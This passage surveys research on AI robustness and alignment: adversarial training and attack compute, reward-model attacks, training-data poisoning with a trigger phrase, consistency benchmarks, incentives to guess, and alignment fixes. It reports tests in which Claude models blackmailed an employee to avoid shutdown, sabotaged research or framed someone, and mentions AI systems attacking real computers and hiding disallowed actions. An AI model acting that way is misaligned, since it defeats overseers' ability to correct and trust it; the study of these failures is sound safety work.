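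Training on a weak attack helped much less against a strong one. After training on random additions, the strongest search succeeded against small models less than 75% of the time, down from more than 95%. Larger models gained less. The researchers suggest that small models benefit just from seeing odd text at the end of an input, while larger ones already handle it and need harder examples.

Larger models coped better when the attacker's added text appeared in a new position. In training, this text had always come at the end, but in one test the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of the robustness they had gained, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Even the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model coped with the new position on spam, but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

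When the added text came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. Perhaps the models had learned to discount strange text only near the end. Howe and colleagues ran this test just once per model because it was expensive, but the failure appeared at every size. Larger models seem to extend the fix a little further from the training examples, but not to every position an attacker might choose.

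### Whether attack or defence gains more from computation

Both sides can spend more, so Howe and colleagues compared what each gains from it. For every model size, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. With both amounts on logarithmic scales, the points lay roughly along a line, which means that

attack compute needed = c × (adversarial training compute)ˢ

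Here s is the slope of the line. When s is 1, doubling the training forces the attacker to double the search, but when s is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple the training to have the same effect.

In the main comparison, which used Pythia models on spam, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so attack success rises if both sides double their compute. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack was new to the model.

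But the lines for larger models were higher, so attackers needed more computation to reach the same 2%. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues as developers increase both model size and adversarial training, attacking could eventually take more computation than defending. At any fixed size they tested, attackers still gain on defenders as both use more computation, so the defender's advantage would have to come from ever larger models.

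The comparison is also between the compute used to attack one input and the compute used to train a model once. A developer can spread the training compute over every later use of the model, while an attacker has to spend compute on each new input. But an attacker may need only one success.

Other defences could change the balance. Howe and colleagues note that training examples can be found with less compute, and they did not test filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, or longer reasoning before the answer. Most of their evidence comes from classifiers, for which an error is easy to define. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

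### Reward models

Training a language model on a reward model's scores can act like an attack on the reward model, even when nobody intends harm. The training effectively searches for answers that score highly, and some of these may exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* measured this weakness directly by altering answers and checking whether the scores changed when they should not have.

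In the first three rows of the table, a search tried to edit a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The figures are the success rates of these searches, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed search counts as 512 edits, the maximum. In the last row, the attack succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good answer.

| Alteration | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
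| Simple spelling and word-order edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Swaps that use the model's internal calculations | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Unrelated sentence added | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

In the first three rows, the 3B model was usually much harder to fool than the others, and the 8B model was about as easy to fool as the 1B. Adding a sentence rarely fooled any of them. There was only one model of each size, so the 3B model's lead may come from its particular training, but the results show that a larger reward model can be less robust than a smaller one.

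Adversarial training with several kinds of altered text improved a separate 3B reward model on all four tests. The success rate of simple edits fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of added sentences fell from 2.33% to 0.03%. The model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed (63.3% before and 62.9% after). Natural-looking word swaps still worked 97.0% of the time, but they took an average of 83 edits instead of 49.

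Adversarially training the reward model also improved a language model trained on its scores. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B once with an ordinary 8B reward model and once with an adversarially trained one. An AI judge preferred the second version's answers in about 46% of comparisons and the first version's in 39–43%, depending on the training settings. The rest were ties.

The study also shows how a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. One test used a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. A short search for adversarial inputs fooled the ordinary retriever 72% of the time and the adversarially trained one only 9%. A longer search raised these figures to almost 100% and 78%. The adversarially trained retriever was still harder to fool, but by a much smaller margin. Likewise, the rates below 5% in Howe and colleagues' experiments hold only for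 the searches they ran.

### Earlier scaling laws for image classifiers

Researchers had already asked whether more computation could solve this problem for images. They usually tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and ships, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy under attack rose from 44% for an early adversarially trained model to 71% for the best model of 2023, while accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%.

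Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers of different sizes using different methods of adversarial training. Among the best results at each level of compute, accuracy under attack grew in proportion to compute to the power of 0.01. Ten times the compute would therefore multiply accuracy by about 1.023, raising a classifier from 60% to only about 61.4%.

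That estimate covers only about a hundredfold range of computation, and the researchers could not fully reproduce one leading result (59.9% in their version, 63.6% in the original). Extra computation also helped more when they added a million artificial images to the training data. Model size mattered more with these images too, so a shortage of data may have been limiting the larger models.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined data more closely. They trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. With perfect images, their main formula is

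loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Poorer images raise E, so no increase in size or quantity can fully make up for them. When the images were good, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

The formula implied that the previous leading model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter model on more images, using the same amount of computation as the larger model. The smaller model was 71.6% accurate under attack, about a percentage point better than the larger one. With more computation, they reached 73.7%, a record at the time.

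They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Approaching that limit would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

Faulty test images caused some of the remaining errors. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best classifier. Assuming they would have been right about all the others, their average accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. Some alterations had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Such a change should alter the answer, so these errors are not robustness failures. Without the 727 images that the researchers judged invalid, the classifier's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but their results show that a score of 100% was probably never possible.

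### Harmful documents in the training data

An attacker who can add documents to a model's training data can teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, rather than having to search for a weakness after training. Many developers train on text from the public web, which strangers can edit. A larger model might seem safer because it usually trains on more text, so a few harmful documents make up a smaller share of the total.

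Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned documents in the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added a fixed number of documents that taught the model to write nonsense after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. Three training runs for each setting gave similar results.

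Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required the same share at both sizes, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the 13B model. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of harmful documents still determined the result. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the effect of the extra clean text.

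The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed number of harmful examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Poisoning may even become easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same few documents.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as writing nonsense or switching language, and no model above 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect in a Pythia model, at a rate that depended on how the harmful examples had been spread through the data. They did not test whether the effect would survive the post-training that models normally receive before release.

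## Consistency on easy questions and guessing at unknown answers

Rare errors can matter even without an attacker trying hundreds of inputs to find one that works, because someone who uses a model for a routine task needs nearly every attempt to work. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. For sixteen in a row, it is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

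### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, and pass^k for the probability that all k are right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With one attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. At 97% accuracy, pass@4 is above 99.99% and pass^4 is 89%.

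Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions. Suppose a model always solves 97 out of 100 questions and always fails the other three. Its accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 97%, and so are pass@16 and pass^16. Clustering makes a long run of successes on one question more likely than it would be if errors were independent, but retrying any of the three failed questions never helps. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore shows how much results vary between attempts.

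A single run cannot measure this variation. A 2026 study of medical assessment, *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the image study of the same name), ran twelve models three times each. Several models that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. This Google DeepMind test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, order or picture. In one family, the model must list the colours of certain letters in a sign, such as the third letter of every word or all the vowels.

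The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools. For a prompt with c right answers in six runs, they calculated

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the right answers, and C(6, 4), which is 15, is the number of ways to choose any four runs. Five right answers give 5/15, or 33%, four give 1/15, or 7%, and three or fewer give zero.

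The main measure, family pass^4, multiplies the scores of a family's four prompts and averages the result over all families. It estimates how often a model would get all sixteen attempts right, four at each prompt. If a model is right in all six runs on three prompts and in five of six on the fourth, the family scores 33%, although 23 of the 24 runs were right.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Those scores would have been much lower if errors were independent. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single attempts, so independent errors would have given it a score of 0.956¹⁶, or about 49%. It scored 80.5%, which means its errors clustered on particular prompts.

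Failures clustered much less within families. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4%, three points below its actual score. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, meaning the model reliably solved the other three versions of the task.

Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. That variant may have been harder in a way the researchers' checks missed, in which case the failures were not purely due to a lack of robustness.

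Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models got at least one right answer in nearly every family. But a model that can solve only one of a family's four prompts would also meet that standard. About half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, where more attempts would probably not have helped.

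The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people tried each original prompt, and the researchers kept only the prompts that at least three of them solved. Even on those prompts, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models. Nobody attempted the variants or repeated a task, so there is no human score for whole families.

### Fast and frontier models

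The table compares some of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort. GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 are small, fast models.

| | One attempt right | At least one of four right | All four right | All sixteen right across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
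| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |

In the full comparison, the five fast models averaged 80% on single attempts and 37% on family pass^4, while the other 13 models averaged 94% and 76%. The gap is larger on family pass^4 mainly because small error rates compound over sixteen attempts.

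Among the frontier models, scores rise less regularly with model tier. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored above the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the difference could be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.6 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5. Kelly and colleagues attribute this largely to Opus refusing some harmless requests, but Opus still trails by 2.6 points when every refused or cut-off response is counted as correct.

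A model's tier is only a rough guide to its size, which developers rarely disclose, and tiers also differ in training. Newer versions can improve greatly within a tier. For example, Claude Fable went from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

The choice of prompts also affects the results. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. The scores therefore measure consistency on known weak spots, and models would probably be more consistent on ordinary easy questions. One of the five models was the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so some prompts may be difficult only for small models, which would exaggerate the frontier tier's advantage. The researchers did not pick prompts to defeat the newest models, because 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished writing the prompts.

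### Visual errors and longer reasoning

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in reading the image, and a second judge attributed 72%. Only 58% of the prompts included images. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Models rarely learn spatial judgment or counting from ordinary captions.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, much as larger models completed well-known sayings when told to end them differently. The fast models made 111 of the 132 slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

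More test-time reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers, helped much more on text tasks than on visual ones. Raising reasoning effort from low to the highest tested level increased family pass^4 by an average of 23 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 4 points on visual tasks. The gain on object counting was 2 points. Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematical tasks and from 66.8% to 69.9% on the visual ones.

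Eight of the 18 models scored lower on visual tasks at high effort, though most of these drops could be due to chance. Longer reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation, but it can do little if the model has misread the picture. Across the whole test, reasoning effort could still matter as much as the choice of model. With more effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.3% to 67.6%, slightly above the higher-tier Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort (65.5%).

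### Whether errors become more random as models grow

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of a model's error is random. They asked the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when the model's answers to a question are averaged, such as a tendency to pick a particular wrong option. Variance is the error that comes from answers changing between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means every error is consistent, and 1 means they are all random.

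The measure can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 80% of attempts and the right answer in the other 20%. Under the squared-error version of the measure, one of several the researchers tried, its bias² is 1.28 and its variance is 0.32, so 20% of its error is random. If the model later gives the wrong answer in only 20% of attempts, its bias² falls to 0.08 and its variance stays at 0.32, so 80% of its error is random even though its answers vary no more than before.

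Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size by giving 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 30 attempts at each question. The attempts used ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in the output. They sorted the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty.

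Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, a smaller share of their errors was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on these questions, so larger models were less likely to settle on one wrong answer but still often weren't consistently right.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a controlled task. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models generally ended closer to that point, but variance made up more of their remaining error.

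Hägele and colleagues assumed that the answer keys were correct. A wrong key would make a model's correct answers look like consistent errors, and these false errors could make up a growing share of the errors on easy questions as models improve. The results also come from one family of language models and may not hold at much larger sizes.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam fit the finding for easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single attempts and failed all four attempts on 2.1% of questions, so nearly all of its errors were consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 31.3% of single attempts but failed all four on only 16.4% of questions.

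Whether errors are random or consistent affects which fixes can work. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three attempts raises its accuracy to 97.2%. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Repeated attempts can reduce random errors, though they take more computation, while consistent errors need a better model or a targeted fix.

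### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

When a model cannot answer a question, the safest response is to say so. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether larger models did this more often. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks, with 15 wordings of each prompt. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into right answers, wrong answers and responses that avoided the question.

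Larger and more heavily instructed models gave more right answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and often gave wrong answers instead. Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a later model gets 60 right, avoids 4 and gets 36 wrong. The later model is three times as accurate, but if avoided questions also count as failures, wrong answers make up 90% of its failures (36 of 40), compared with 38% (30 of 80) for the earlier model.

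Comparing models with and without instruction training separated the effects of that training from those of scale. Among models without instruction training, wrong answers became considerably more common as training compute increased. Instruction-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty, so users could not rely on a model to decline questions that were too hard for it.

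However, the early models often avoided questions by producing text that did not answer them, and their avoidance was seldom a sign of caution. Avoidance declined partly because models learned to respond properly. The instructed models were more likely to avoid a question by saying that they did not know, although this improvement was not consistent.

The models also had no range of easy questions on which they never failed. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the newest models tested date from 2023 and none used long reasoning.

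### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because developers train and test them with scoring rules that reward guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else zero, guessing scores slightly higher on average than answering "I don't know".

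Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model declines to answer those 40, and the other guesses.

| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with one point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 40 |

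The guessing model gets a higher score under ordinary scoring even though it has no more knowledge. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The other gave partial credit, but a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

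p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is above t. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, as in the table. With a threshold of 90%, it is nine points. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives three.)

This is a problem with the training objective, so a larger model trained and selected under the same rules is also rewarded for guessing. It can give fewer wrong answers because it has learned more facts, but Kalai and colleagues show that some facts are hard for any model to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That limit depends on the data, not on the number of parameters. Their case for new scoring rules is theoretical, and they did not train a model under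 those rules.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a private set of 3,000 questions with open answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which include those it declined. In the table above, the rate would be 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

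In autumn 2026, this rate varied widely among strong models. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. With 3,000 questions, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

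A model with a higher guessing rate can still give fewer wrong answers in total. A model that fails to answer 20 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of those gives about 12 wrong answers, while one that fails on 60 and guesses on 25% of those gives 15. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, and those that a more knowledgeable model misses are probably harder.

These figures show that a strong model does not have to guess often. They cannot show the effect of model size, because the companies trained the models differently and Artificial Analysis did not test them all at the same reasoning effort.

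Developers can lower the rate from one version to the next without giving up accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, though the two models may also differ in size. Small models can have low rates too. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 25%.

Some scoring rules have begun to reward models for avoiding wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding wrong guesses at 5%. With those weights, the model in the example that declines would earn 11 of the 15 available points, and the one that guesses would earn 7.

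Guessing less and being consistent on easy questions appear to be separate skills. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 on Humanity's First Exam but guessed on more than half of the knowledge questions it could not answer. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 16 points lower on the exam but almost never guessed.

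## Whether a targeted fix carries over, and what it damages

A targeted fix can raise a model's test score without removing the cause of the failure. Suppose a model accepts false claims from users who say they are professors, and a developer trains it on 1,000 conversations in which it corrects a professor's mistake. The model may learn to judge claims by the evidence, or it may only learn to contradict professors. Either way, it would score well on similar conversations. But a model that has only learned to contradict professors will still accept false claims from doctors, and it will now be wrong whenever a professor is right.

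Three checks can tell these outcomes apart:

- New examples of the same failure, with different wording or in a different setting.
- Related failures that probably have the same cause, such as giving way to doctors.
- Unrelated abilities, such as following instructions and helping with harmless requests.

A fix can work in one test and fail in another. Adversarial training protected classifiers against longer attacks but not against text added at the beginning of the input. Fine-tuning on altered requests made code models slightly worse at handling unaltered ones. Training on claims about film reviews and similar material also stopped larger PaLM models from agreeing with incorrect sums.

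### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several fixes for a failure that appeared when Anthropic's Claude models worked as agents, using tools such as email with little supervision. In one fictional test, the model learned that an employee who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and some models threatened to reveal it. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

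Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. At the time, Anthropic used almost only chat conversations without tools to teach its models to avoid harm, and the researchers conclude that this training did not cover the new setting. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, in which an AI could have reached its goal unethically but did not. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses using extra instructions that encouraged openness and careful thought about the right thing to do, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed ethics more often, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

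In another dataset, which contains no agents, a user describes an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the model gives advice.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
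| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of similar scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and its effect carried over better. In a separate automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits, so a developer who relied on the original three tests would have thought the model much safer than it was.

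Released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training. This comparison is less controlled because the models differ in more than their alignment training (the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend).

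### Giving reasons as well as examples

In the second and third rows of the table, the model behaves well in every training example, so good behaviour alone cannot explain the drop from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasons given in the responses.

Removing steps from the process that produced the advice data gave more support for this. Claude normally drafted each user's question, improved it, wrote an answer and rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. When Claude did not improve the questions, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 2%, which could be chance. When it did not rewrite the answers, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no training.

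However, the rewriting may also have made the answers clearer or more cautious, and the experiment doesn't separate these changes from changes in the reasoning. A better test would compare equally careful answers with and without the reasons.

The researchers also tried to teach the principles without any example conversations. They took a base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained it on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Neither rate is comparable with the 22% in the table, which is a finished model's average over three tests.

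The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. This matters because a developer may apply a fix early and then train the model for much longer on other things. In a related result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), as summarised by Anthropic, models generalised better from later alignment training when they had first learned the content of such a document.

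Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence of how their methods work at other sizes. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward.

Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measurement, but Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The two accounts can both be right, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over to a limited set of tests, which leaves many situations untested.

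### Fixes found by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared far more fixes than people could have tried by hand. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting a faulty reward and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the work went as follows:

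1. Four agents searched for earlier research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
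5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and started again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across tests, which is zero if any test score doesn't improve. On sycophancy, for example, the best method achieved 67.7% of the possible improvement in giving honest feedback and 33.3% in judging users' personal conflicts. Its overall score was 26.4%, which implies about 8% on the remaining test.

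For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. Some of these tests were quite different from the ones they had seen. For hidden instructions, the new test used an agent with tools instead of ordinary text. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, so the extra parameters had not made the fixes unnecessary.

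Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations, talks to the model under test and scores that model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. For two failures, they audited methods from different places in the ranking.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
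| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did almost as well in the audit as the winners. The winners' extra gains on the tests may have come from features of those tests, although small models may also have little room to improve further. The audit covered only four methods per failure, too few to settle the question. One method near the bottom of the ranking had a slightly positive test score but made the model more deceptive than it was before training.

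The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. A few agents even resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

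### Choosing a fix with one test or several

Using several tests seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test of hidden instructions, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2.0% on a second test and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team with a different test. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. Each team improved greatly on its own test, but when the researchers ran the three winning methods on tests that the teams had not used, the average change was close to zero.

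More varied training data can also help. Kutasov and colleagues took chat tasks with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more complicated background instructions. The model never needed the tools, and the user's request stayed the same. Mixing in these altered tasks still made behaviour in the agent tests improve faster during reinforcement learning, though the effect was small but statistically significant. Apparently the model had partly learned to behave well only in conversations that looked like plain chat.

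### Changes to the training objective

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the data or the objective mattered more for sycophancy in Qwen3.5 2B, by restricting what the agents could change.

| What the agents could change | Best overall score |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, including the model's own answers, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
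| Any data, plus one addition to the objective | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

The addition was a penalty for differing from a frozen copy of the original model. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the copy's probability for each possible next token, and q is the probability from the model in training. If the copy gives two tokens 70% and 30%, and the model in training gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.18. It is zero when p and q match. The copy can, for example, see a question without the user's opinion while the model in training sees it with the opinion. Ordinary fine-tuning only trains the model on which token to write, whereas this penalty also trains it on how likely the alternatives should be.

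This one change accounted for about two thirds of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning with any data and unrestricted methods. Most of the unrestricted methods also altered the model's internal activations, typically to make the copy itself less sycophantic.

The result fits the view that sycophancy comes partly from the training objective. But it covers only one failure in one small model, with a single run for each restriction. Chen and colleagues also did not run the unseen test or the audit on these methods, so the table shows how much the objective helped on the chosen tests but not how well the improvement carried over.

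### The amount of training data

Across the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, larger training sets were not associated with better scores. This finding is observational, because the agents chose the amount of data together with everything else about a method, and an agent might have used more data when an approach was working badly. All the methods also had the same half-hour training limit, which leaves little time to benefit from a very large dataset.

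Misbehaviour fell from about 3% to 1% when Kutasov and colleagues increased one kind of data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens. Their advice data achieved as much with 3 million tokens, so choosing better data can greatly reduce the amount needed.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, but training on it raised the model's score in an audit of ten failures to 65%, close to the 72% of the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours the small dataset, because Sonnet 5 chose it for its score in the same audit, while Anthropic's full training also had to prevent failures that the audit does not cover.

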